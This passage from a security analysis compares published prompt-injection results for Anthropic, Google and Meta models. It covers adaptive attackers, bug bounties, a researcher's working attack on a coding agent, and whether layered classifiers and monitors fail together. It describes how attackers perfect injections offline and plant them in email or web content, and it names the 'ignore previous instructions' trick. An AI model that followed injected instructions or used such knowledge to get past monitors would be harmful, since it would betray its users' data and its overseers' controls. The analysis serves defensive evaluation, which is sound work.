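| Coding, Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 24/40 | 0.43% | 10/40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23/40 | 2.09% | 15/40 |
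| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13/40 | 0.18% | 4/40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.7 | 0.46% | 1/14 | 0.61% | 2/14 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7/14 | 5.11% | 8/14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1/14 | 0.25% | 1/14 |
| Browser, Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 101/129 | 4.2% | 16/129 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 (May) | 31.5% | 81/129 | 0.5% | 5/129 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 (July, auto mode) | 31.5% | 81/129 | 0.08% | 1/129 |
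| Browser, Opus 5 (auto mode) | 3.70% | 11/129 | 0% | 0/129 |

Auto mode, in the last two rows, is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Opus 4.8 appears twice in the browser test because Anthropic tested it with different safeguards in May and July.

### What a reader can check

The safeguards help much more on some surfaces than on others. For Opus 4.8 in May, they cut the share of successful attempts by a factor of about sixty in the browser, but only by 3.4 in coding and 1.4 in computer use. Against an attacker with 200 attempts, they made no measurable difference in computer use. Attacks succeeded in seven scenarios without the safeguards and eight with them, a rise Anthropic traces to one scenario that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. A customer who read only the browser result would overestimate how much the safeguards protect a computer-use agent.

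Extended thinking doesn't have a consistent effect either. Without safeguards, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in coding with thinking on, compared with 17.44% with it off. In the browser, the rate was higher with thinking on, at 31.5% compared with 17.8%.

Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, which few companies volunteer about a new product. But its wording understated the change. It called the coding result with safeguards a slight regression, although the share of attempts that succeeded rose almost fivefold, from 0.43% to 2.09%. In computer use without safeguards, that share rose fifteenfold.

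Anthropic also wrote in the summary of the May card that its safeguards close the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 in practice. Readers can check this only because Anthropic published results with and without safeguards for both models, and those results do not support the claim for coding or computer use. With safeguards on both models, attackers succeeded in 15 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 10 against Opus 4.7, and in computer use the counts were eight and two. Perhaps Anthropic meant that Opus 4.8 with safeguards is about as resistant as Opus 4.7 without them. That is true in coding (2.09% against 2.34%) but not in computer use (5.11% against 0.46%). In the browser, Opus 4.8 already had the lower rate, so there was no gap to close.

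The apparent size of the regression also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In the coding tests without safeguards, three times as many attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7, but the number of scenarios with at least one success was nearly the same (23 and 24). An attacker with 200 tries would therefore have done about equally well against either model, even though a single try was more likely to succeed against Opus 4.8.

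Comparing the two cards also makes Opus 5's gains look more modest. In July, Anthropic called it its most robust Opus-class model to date on every surface tested and reported a large improvement over Opus 4.8 in computer use. The July tables omit Opus 4.7, whose May result in computer use was practically the same as Opus 5's, with attacks succeeding in 0.46% of attempts and one scenario. Opus 5's improvement in computer use therefore mostly reversed a decline in Opus 4.8. In coding, Opus 5 clearly improved on both earlier models. Opus 4.8's published results in coding and computer use are identical in the two cards, which suggests that the tests did not change and that the comparison is fair.

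More capable models are not always more resistant. In May, Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually capable model that Anthropic had not generally released, let no attack through in the 40 coding scenarios with extended thinking on. In July, its successor, Mythos 5, failed in eight of them. Both results were without safeguards. In the browser, 5.9% of attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview and 29.7% against Mythos 5. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best browser result without safeguards, at 0.93%. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic placed the model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

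A simple arithmetic check also clarifies one of Anthropic's labels. The May table for coding lists 7.03% under "1 attempt", so VentureBeat (2026) reported it as the success rate of single attempts. But one try at each of 40 scenarios could only give a multiple of 2.5%. The figure fits 562 successes in 8,000 attempts, or 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, and in July Anthropic described the same number as the share of all attempts that succeed. Because Shade refines its attacks as it goes, its average over 200 attempts may be higher than its success rate on the first. An attacker who could send only one message might therefore succeed less than 7.03% of the time.

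With thinking off and no safeguards, attackers reached their goal against Opus 4.7 in 74.2% of browser scenarios. No whole number out of 129 gives that percentage, but 95 out of 128 does, and the total would be 128 if the model never saw the injection in one environment. Checks like these make careless reporting less likely, but they cannot confirm that the tests were good.

### How strong were the attackers?

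The browser test gave Opus 4.8 an advantage over Opus 4.7, because the red-teamers adapted their attacks to Opus 4.7 and then used the same attacks on every other model in the table. VentureBeat's description of a browser attacker that adapted in real time is therefore true only of the work on Opus 4.7. Some of the attacks must have worked because of behaviour peculiar to Opus 4.7, and Anthropic points out that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 against Shade in both other tests, so the fall from 40.0% to 31.5% in the browser is weak evidence that it resists browser attacks better.

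The coding test has a similar limitation. Shade had an advantage as the attacker because it had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, but it had trained against older models, which helps the newer ones. An outsider cannot tell which effect is larger.

Anthropic does not state how many red-teamers worked on the browser attacks or for how long. The best evidence about the strength of its attackers is that attacks succeeded more often each time it brought in stronger ones. In February, as VentureBeat reported, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. After Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade, attackers got through in 36 of 40 coding scenarios against Sonnet 4.6, a model of the same generation, with thinking on and safeguards off. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 had also been close to zero on Anthropic's previous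 browser test, before the red-teamers' attacks worked in 81 of the 129 new environments.

Anthropic deserves credit for paying for a harder browser test and publishing the resulting rate of 31.5%, when it could have kept the old test and published a rate close to zero. VentureBeat put the 31.5% in a subheading but thought it counted in Anthropic's favour, because no other large developer had published anything comparable. Any new rate of zero still calls for caution, because the earlier ones lasted only until a stronger attacker was used.

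For the May card, Gray Swan also ran a one-week bug bounty, in which expert testers competed for prizes by attacking Claude and other companies' models. The bounty had 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browsing, and the testers did not know which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies. Claude ran without its product safeguards, while the competitors ran in their production configurations, so the comparison, if anything, disadvantaged Claude.

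This bounty was a test against live, adaptive people. Anthropic divides the successes by all submitted attempts, but the rules allowed each tester only one success per scenario and model, even if they had found an attack that worked every time. The rate therefore measures how hard it was to find a working attack, and a finished attack might succeed far more often.

### Claude in Chrome and the API

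Companies that build Claude into their own software usually do so through the API, which lets their programs send requests to the model. VentureBeat warns that the model available through the API lacks the safeguards behind the 0.5% browser rate. That rate applies to Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, two Anthropic products that can operate a browser. For an API customer whose agent browses the web with Opus 4.8, the closest published figure is 31.5%.

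Some of the missing protection is hard to replace. Anthropic relies on probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal numerical states as it processes text. They inspect the results of a tool call, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Customers who see only the model's output can't access those states. They can add their own text classifier or ask a person to approve risky actions, but the result is a different system whose success rate is unknown.

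The 31.5% is also not the rate for the customer's own agent, which will have different instructions and tools, and perhaps access to more valuable data. An attacker has much less to gain from hijacking an agent that can only read pages and write summaries than from hijacking one that can send money.

The difference between product and API can change which model a customer should choose. With auto mode on, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 all had a rate of zero in the browser test. With no safeguards, the rates were 3.70%, 0.93% and 29.7%, respectively. On these figures, someone using Anthropic's products with auto mode has no reason to prefer one model to another, but for an API customer, Mythos 5 is about thirty times as easy to hijack per attempt as Sonnet 5. This matters beyond the few customers with access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic extends that model's results on malicious attacks to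 Claude Fable 5, which was its most capable model on general sale in July.

There is also a gap in the rates for Anthropic's own products. In July Anthropic explained that Cowork always has safeguards, because the probes stay on even when auto mode is off. But the July browser test covers only the model without safeguards and the model with full auto mode. Cowork with auto mode off falls somewhere between these, and the card gives no figure for it. For coding and computer use, there are rates for the probes alone but none for auto mode.

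### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n bound from the first section, an attacker with ten attempts, using attacks like those in the test, could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Anthropic recorded zero both with and without thinking, but it used the same scenarios each time, so the two results can't be combined into a sample of 258.

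The attacks also appear to be the ones from May, since the results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are again identical in the two cards. If so, the red-teamers had refined them against Opus 4.7 and had no chance to adapt them to how Opus 5 behaves or what auto mode blocks.

Auto mode also contributed more to the zero than Opus 5 did, although The Decoder's headline credited the model. With auto mode on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against Mythos 5. Without safeguards, attackers had reached their goal against Mythos 5 in 71 scenarios. On Gray Swan's shared benchmark, where Opus 5 ran without added safeguards, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%.

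Auto mode combines the probes, which inspect what comes in, with a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions before the model takes them. Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because they act at different points, so an attack has to defeat both. But having to defeat both layers doesn't make their failures statistically independent. An instruction that looks like an ordinary part of the task may get past the probes, and the action it leads to may get past the classifier for the same reason. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get through when the misses are unrelated, but 10% get through when both layers miss the same attacks. Anthropic could settle the point for its own attack set by publishing how many attacks each layer missed and how many got past both.

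### The outside test of auto mode

Auto mode matters most in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A coding agent can ask the user to approve each command that might do damage, but a person who gets dozens of these requests a day will soon approve them without reading. Auto mode replaces some of the requests with the classifier's judgement. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, writes that auto mode became the default in August, so many users now depend on it.

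Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test its models' resistance to prompt injection. According to the published account quoted by Willison (2026), the firm used 72 indirect-injection scenarios withheld from Anthropic, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Crosley gives the reported attack success rate for Opus 5 as 0.00%, from ten runs of each scenario.

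An important advantage of this test over Anthropic's own is that Anthropic did not have the scenarios, so it could not have trained its models or its classifier on them, even by accident. But "0.00%" implies more precision than the sample supports. If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 0.4%. Counting the 72 scenarios instead, which is safer when scenarios are run repeatedly, gives a bound of about 4%.

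On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a targeted attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three of five runs. He also reported a second variant that worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

Crosley reports Rehberger's caution that these samples are small and do not give a general attack success rate. Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But the small sample cannot explain the conflict with the commissioned test. If the true rate were 4%, the highest rate consistent with that test, three or more successes in five runs would occur less than one time in a thousand.

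More likely, the two tests measured different things. The commissioned test estimated how often attacks succeed across a range of scenarios, while Rehberger's five runs measured how reliably one finished attack works. A researcher can discard any number of failed ideas before finding an attack worth reporting, and the five runs do not include those failures. It is therefore possible that nearly all injections fail against auto mode while this one usually works. The two tests may also have used different versions of the product, since Anthropic can update it at any time.

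For a user, the reliability of the best available attack may matter more than the average over many poor ones. Anthropic argues in the Opus 5 card that its tests are deliberately harsh. It says real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. This is a fair point about a bank's private agent, whose instructions and tools an outsider can only guess at, but it is much weaker for Claude Code, which anyone can install. A criminal can practise on their own copy for as long as it takes, then plant the finished attack once, where other people's agents will read it. Custom settings or a locked-down network might still make the attack fail on a particular machine, but the attacker can do most of the work without risking detection.

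Even a well-run test by an outside firm could not settle the matter. Withholding the scenarios from Anthropic prevented it from training on them but did not make the attacks more varied. Without the scenarios, no one else can repeat the test or check whether it included anything close to Rehberger's attack. A commissioned test also covers only the product and configuration the client chooses, for as long as the client pays. Rehberger had no such limits, and he needed only one successful attack to show that auto mode could fail.

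Willison, who has written about prompt injection for years, said he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He cited malicious third-party software packages as one kind of attack that worried him. He had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026 and hopes the rest of the year will prove him wrong.

Anthropic did not respond when the technology site The Register asked for comment on Rehberger's finding, and had not addressed it publicly by about the start of September, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger advises users to run coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the computer and the network, and not to trust the model's output. David C also prefers limits outside the model. A sandbox that blocks unknown network addresses will stop an agent from sending data to them even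 when both the model and the classifier have failed.

### Anthropic's answers to the six questions

1. **Which attacks, and can anyone see them?** The browser environments, the red-teamers' attacks and the Shade scenarios are private, as are the 72 scenarios of the commissioned test. On this question Anthropic does no better than OpenAI. What it does publish is enough to compare models, surfaces and safeguards within a test.

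2. **Did the attacker adapt?** In the bug bounty, yes. Shade adapts too, although for coding it had trained against older models. The browser attacks were adaptive only against Opus 4.7. Anthropic's bounty for Opus 5 was still in preparation when the July card came out, so the card has no result from people attacking that model live.

3. **What is the unit?** Anthropic usually gives both the share of attempts and the number of scenarios, along with the number of tries at each, which OpenAI does not do for GPT-Red. The "1 attempt" heading in the May card was a lapse, and the July card has clearer labels. There are still no success counts for individual scenarios, so a reader cannot work out the rate for an attacker with, say, five attempts.

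4. **Which configuration?** Anthropic names the safeguards more precisely than OpenAI, especially in July. But "with safeguards" in the May browser table and "with auto mode" in the July one are different configurations, and anyone who reads the fall for Opus 4.8 from 0.5% to 0.08% as an improvement in the model will be wrong.

5. **What did the defence cost?** Here the answer is poor. Anthropic defends the regression in coding by saying that Opus 4.8 offers a better trade-off between robustness and false positives, and that the model less often mistakes harmless content for an injection. That may well be right, and a customer might gladly accept somewhat more risk in return for far fewer interruptions. But one side of the trade-off has rates to two decimal places and the other has none. The injection results for Opus 5 likewise come without a false-positive rate for the probes or for auto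 mode's classifier. The zero in the browser test would look the same whether that classifier wrongly blocked one harmless action in a hundred or one in a thousand.

6. **Who ran the test?** Anthropic ran the browser, coding and computer-use tests itself, with an attacker from Gray Swan in two of them and hired professionals in the other. Gray Swan hosted the bug bounty, and an outside firm tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. The one result here that Anthropic neither ran nor commissioned is Rehberger's, from fifteen runs.

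## Google: a claim without a figure, followed by an outside measurement

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it claimed increased resistance to prompt injection but gave no attack success rate. In October 2026 it reported rates for two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, and by December both had outperformed all their competitors in two outside tests. Those results are useful to anyone choosing a model now, but much less useful for judging Google's earlier claim, which was about a different model.

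### What Google disclosed about Gemini 3

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found no injection benchmark and no rate for any surface in Google's material on Gemini 3. The launch materials described stronger resistance but gave no figure. Google had also tested the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but those tests did not cover prompt injection.

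Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) supports this account, as it does not contain the term "prompt injection". The two main risks it lists are jailbreaks and a possible decline in quality over long conversations. Its summary of the framework tests covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; and misalignment. These concern harm that a model could help someone do or might do by itself. Prompt injection falls outside the framework's scope because it turns a model against a user who has done nothing wrong, so its absence from the tests does not suggest that Google was hiding a bad result.

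Google DeepMind reports the safety results in the card's table only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as a 3.7% change for unjustified refusals. If the table had included prompt injection, readers would have learned by what percentage resistance had improved, but not how often attacks worked.

Outsiders had some figures for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gray Swan chart that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 the same month showed Gemini 3 Pro to be much less resistant than Opus 4.5, though the chart probably included direct attacks and jailbreaks. The networking company Cisco later tested 15 models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.1% of the time with a single message and 73.3% over a conversation. Cisco's attackers appear to have been users talking to the model, so the test has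 little bearing on instructions hidden in an email.

Neither test refutes Google's claim, because "increased" resistance means more resistance than Gemini 2.5 had. Even if most persistent attackers succeed against the new model, it is still an improvement if nearly all of them succeeded against the old one. Checking the claim would require results for both models on the same attacks.

### The 2025 tests of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5

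Google had published that kind of comparison for the previous generation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks Gemini models that can call tools and read a user's data. Google DeepMind tested the model itself, without the safeguards that Google adds in its products.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attackers that write an injection, such as a malicious email, and use the response to refine the text. Google then tries the finished injection on a varied set of conversations that the attacker has not seen. To do well, one email has to extract sensitive information from many different users' conversations, which is a realistic requirement for a criminal who sends the same message to thousands of people.

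One of these programs uses a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP. It generates several injections, tries them on the target, discards the ones that do badly and develops the others further, without needing to know how the model works inside. According to SecurityWeek, TAP's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Between the two versions, Google trained Gemini on many scenarios containing injections from its automated attackers, teaching it to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's request.

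That is a large improvement, but one attack still worked more than half the time. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the post that introduced the paper, calls Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. This result is consistent with that description, but a customer who read only the post could easily have imagined a rate much lower than 53.6%. The claim for Gemini 3 was also comparative, and no paper supported it.

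The 53.6% should not be compared with the one-attempt rates in the earlier sections. If Google measured it as described above, it is how often an injection works once the attacker has perfected it, which makes it closer to Rehberger's three successes in five runs against Claude Code. The fall from 99.8% may also overstate the general improvement, because Google used its own automated attackers both to train Gemini 2.5 and to test it. OpenAI's results with GPT-Red have the same weakness.

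The paper also warns about fixed attack sets. Google tried adaptive attacks on defences for Gemini 2.0, and SecurityWeek reports that these raised the attack success rate in 16 of 24 cases. So Google knew how to run a demanding injection test months before it released Gemini 3, and it may well have run one on that model without publishing the result.

### Layers of defence without error rates

Google has said more about how its safeguards are designed than about how well they work. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes the protections for Gemini agents that browse websites, run code and work across a user's files. In its example, a user asks why the last electricity bill was so high. Gemini searches the user's email and the utility company's website, and one of the emails it finds is a fake promotion with hidden instructions to send private details to an outside link.

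Several safeguards are meant to protect the user's data from that email. Injection classifiers scan emails, files and web pages before they reach the part of the system that plans the agent's actions. Further checks look for signs of injection as the model reads. Fixed rules outside the model limit which web addresses the agent can open or send information to. A separate agent reviews proposed actions and is designed to ask the user before any with serious consequences. Code runs on an isolated virtual machine.

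Google says it uses fixed rules because no detector catches every injection attempt. But it gives no recall or false-positive rate for the classifiers, so a customer cannot tell whether they miss one injection in ten or one in a thousand. It also gives no rate for the agent that reviews actions. The address rules apply whether or not anything has recognised the attack. An outside tester could plant a link to an unapproved address and see whether Gemini opens it. Those rules protect against leaks, but they would not stop an injection that tells the agent to delete a file.

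Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre holds a similar view.

### Argon and Carbon

At the end of September 2026, Google released Argon only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google wanted to strengthen four safeguards before a wide release, including resistance to prompt injection. The wide release came about two weeks later, and this time Google gave a figure. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests.

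The formal documents had also grown. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, describes a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. Unlike the Gemini 3 Pro card, the report covers prompt injection. According to its summary, Argon did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on all the injection tests and resisted attacks "in most test scenarios", with the details in a later section. "Most" would be accurate whether attacks succeeded 1% or 40% of the time. Mowshowitz considers Argon's resistance world class, but complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant, and that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always won.

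Carbon followed on 28 October, again for selected defenders first. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon resisted every attack in Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection, and that Argon's 0.7% comes from the same benchmark. In late November, Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, the obvious place for a customer to look for details, had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon. Google may have published the details elsewhere.

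Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* cautioned that the 0% was no guarantee, and two outside tests soon recorded successes.

### The outside results

Gray Swan, which says it funds its public evaluations itself, launched a public tracker of model risks in December 2026. iAfrica reports that attacks succeeded least often within 15 attempts against Argon and Carbon, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same two figures and adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

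The other test, *FrontierBreach*, comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells security services and so benefits when customers worry about their agents. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in use, with goals that included stealing data and installing ransomware. Carbon and Argon again had the two lowest rates among 22 models.

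| Test | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, as announced by Google | 0.7% | 0% |
| Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attempts | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| FrontierBreach, with 95% margins | 4.3% ± 2.9 | 2.4% ± 2.2 |

Google's zero for Carbon is compatible with the tracker's 2.5%. A 2.5% success rate within 15 attempts requires an average of at least 0.17% per attempt, or one success in 600. If the true rate were close to that minimum, a test with a few hundred attacks would more likely than not record no successes. Argon's two Gray Swan figures can also be reconciled. If 0.7% is a one-attempt rate, the formula for repeated attempts gives 10% within 15, and the tracker's lower figure would mean that the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios.

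The table gives no good reason to prefer one Gemini 4 model to the other. Argon is ahead by 0.2 percentage points in the tracker, and Carbon by 1.9 in FrontierBreach. All the percentages on PromptArmor's leaderboard fit counts out of 210, which would mean five successful attacks against Carbon and nine against Argon. A gap of four could easily be chance. Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra (16 successful attacks) and Claude Fable 5.2 (21) is harder to attribute to chance. PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", which could mean 210 cases with five attempts each or 42 cases run five times. If it means 42 cases, the effective sample is much smaller and the margins of error should be wider.

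PromptArmor also states that its benchmark is the only one known to have achieved successful attacks on Carbon. That claim was consistent with Google's reported zero, but Gray Swan's tracker has since made it out of date. PromptArmor's commercial interest is a reason to check how alarming its attacks are, but it does not explain why Google's models came first. Two testers with different attacks and interests reached the same conclusion about the top of the table, which I find more persuasive than either result alone.

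### What the later results mean for the earlier claim

VentureBeat advised buyers to treat a surface as untested if the vendor had never published a rate for it. This rule is sensible for deciding how much freedom to give an agent, because buyers can't rely on results they haven't seen. But it is a poor way to guess which product is weakest, because companies keep results private for many reasons, including legal caution and not wanting to help attackers. Google's 2025 paper also shows that the company was doing serious work on the problem.

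The good results for Gemini 4 do not show what evidence Google had for its claim in November 2025, or whether Gemini 3 resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 did. They came about a year after the claim, for models that Google had since trained and deliberately strengthened against injection. Results also vary widely among Google's recent models. In FrontierBreach, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, succeeded in 22.4% of cases, about five times the rate for Argon. A company running an agent on an older or cheaper Gemini model should look for a result for that model.

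The claim about Gemini 3 may have been true. Google could still support it by publishing the results of the same attacks on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, with the number of attempts.

### Google's answers to the six questions

1. **Which attacks, and can anyone see them?** For Gemini 3 Google named no injection test at all. For Gemini 2.5 it described its automated attackers in public, which lets other researchers build similar ones. Its headline figures for Gemini 4 rest on a Gray Swan benchmark, so Google at least did not write the attacks.

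2. **Did the attacker adapt?** In the 2025 paper, yes, and Google showed why it matters. The press accounts of the 0.7% and 0% leave open whether anyone adapted the attacks to Argon or Carbon.

3. **What is the unit?** Google's figures for Gemini 4 reached the public as bare percentages, without a number of attempts or scenarios. The tracker's unit, success within 15 attempts, is clearer.

4. **Which configuration?** The 2025 tests were of the model without product safeguards. Google says it ran Carbon's outside cybersecurity evaluations without guardrails, but it is unclear whether that also applies to the injection benchmark. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons.

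5. **What did the defence cost?** The refusal score in the Gemini 3 Pro card concerns borderline requests from users, so it does not measure harmless emails or web pages blocked as injections. Google gives no false-positive rate with its description of the classifiers that protect Gemini agents. On this question it does no better than OpenAI or Anthropic.

6. **Who ran the test?** Google ran the 2025 tests itself. Gray Swan produced the tracker's results and PromptArmor those of FrontierBreach, which gives Gemini 4 two outside measurements. Gemini 3 Pro's clearest outside result on injection appeared in a chart published by Anthropic, one of Google's competitors.

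## Injection classifiers: published accuracy and performance on other data

Google uses injection classifiers to scan what its agents read but gives no error rates for them. The 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic contain attack success rates for models with safeguards on, but no false-positive rates for those safeguards. Outsiders know much more about PromptGuard 2, a classifier that Meta released in 2025 for anyone to download. Several research groups have since tested it on other data, and it caught far fewer attacks than in Meta's own tests.

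### From a score to a decision

An injection classifier scores how much a piece of content, such as an email or a web page, resembles an injection, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. When the score exceeds a threshold the developer has set, the software raises an alarm and then drops the content, stops the agent or asks the user what to do. PromptGuard 2, for example, is a small language model with 86 million parameters, which Meta trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It takes about 92 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on a data-centre chip, so it can check pages as the agent reads them.

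Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless content. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports results for one classifier at several thresholds. At 0.5, the classifier caught 66.7% of indirect injections and flagged 6.8% of harmless texts. At 0.9, it caught 53.1% and flagged 3.7%. With the threshold set so that it flagged only 0.4% of harmless texts, it caught 20.5% of the injections.

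Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. A classifier can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks when its false-positive rate is low enough for practical use. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), Meta's paper on PromptGuard 2, compared the classifier with its predecessor on a private set of English jailbreaks. The AUC was 0.987 for the old version and 0.98 for the new one, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the old version caught 21.2% of the attacks and the new one 97.5%. The AUC can mislead in this way because most of the thresholds that count towards it would flag too much ordinary text for any product to use.

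### Why the share of attacks matters

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. If one web page in 10,000 contains an injection, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate.

The share of attacks in the test can even decide which of two classifiers looks better. Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, asked general-purpose language models to judge whether prompts were attacks. On a benchmark from the company Qualifire, in which about 40% of the prompts are jailbreaks, Phi-4-mini labelled 76.0% of prompts correctly and Gemma 3 only 64.5%. Gemma had recognised 98.6% of the jailbreaks but 41.9% of the harmless prompts, while Phi had recognised 48.1% and 94.6%. If 80% of the prompts had been jailbreaks, the same rates would have given Gemma about 87% and Phi about 57%. (Elsewhere in the paper, Phi's recall on this benchmark is 38.2%, but only 48.1% fits its overall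 score.)

Precision depends on the share of attacks too. If π is the share of pages that contain an injection, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With 99% recall, a 1% false-positive rate and one injected page in 10,000, about one alarm in a hundred is real, as in the mail-service example in the first section. Better recall would hardly help, since it is already 99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly the share of injected pages. To demonstrate a rate that low, the developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless pages without a single false alarm, by the 3/n bound.

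One in 10,000 is an illustration, and the real share will differ between a public inbox and a company's own files. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on this share, so a buyer can use them in the formula with an estimate of the share in its own traffic.

The false-positive rate depends on the kind of harmless text. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in one public collection but 17.4% of the emails from the Enron archive. The overall rate of 6.8% would badly understate the false positives for a firm with an email agent.

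### What Meta reported

Meta offers the PromptGuard 2 classifier as part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of safeguards that it also uses in its own production systems. A second component, AlignmentCheck, uses a large language model to compare the agent's actions and reasoning with the user's request. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 realistic tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work.

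| Safeguards | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The 1.75% result is for the two safeguards together, and AlignmentCheck provided most of the protection. With both safeguards on, the agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks than with neither, and AlignmentCheck caused most of that drop.

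Readers can use Meta's figures, but not Anthropic's for auto mode, to check whether two layers of defence fail independently. In Meta's test, PromptGuard missed 43% of the attacks that had worked on the unprotected agents, and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. If those misses had been unrelated, about 7% of these attacks would have got past both safeguards, giving an attack success rate of 1.2%. The measured rate was about 40% higher, which suggests that the two safeguards shared some weaknesses, although each still added protection.

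The test was fairly lenient. Meta scanned recorded runs of ten models under a single type of attack. Because the runs were already recorded, the attacker could not reword an injection after a scanner flagged it. Meta counted a successful attack as prevented if a scanner flagged the run, whether or not the agent could still have done the user's task. In the paper, Meta describes the attacks as a narrow class and warns that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against more varied ones.

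Meta built PromptGuard 2 to detect explicit tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, rather than all prompt injections. The first version tried to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal, and it flagged too much harmless text. A classifier that receives only the text can't check it against the user's request, and "please forward this to the accounts department" could be an attack or a normal sentence in an email. An attack worded like an ordinary email may contain none of the tricks that PromptGuard 2 was built to detect.

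*AutoDojo* (2026) shows that PromptGuard's effect depends on the type of task. With fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the classifier lowered the attack success rate from 28.9% to 20.0% in shopping tasks and from 80.0% to 70.5% in daily-life tasks. In GitHub tasks, the rate was 41.1% without the classifier and 44.4% with it.

Even so, Meta's disclosure is unusually good. Meta reports recall at a stated false-positive rate and lets anyone test the classifier. For AlignmentCheck, it reports recall above 80% with a false-positive rate below 4% on its public benchmark of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios. However, it has not released the jailbreak set behind PromptGuard's 97.5% result.

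### OpenAI, Microsoft and the security vendors

OpenAI described an injection monitor in the January 2025 system card for Operator, an early browser agent. OpenAI's 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's attacks are for the model with safeguards, so they do not separate the attacks a classifier caught from those the model ignored by itself.

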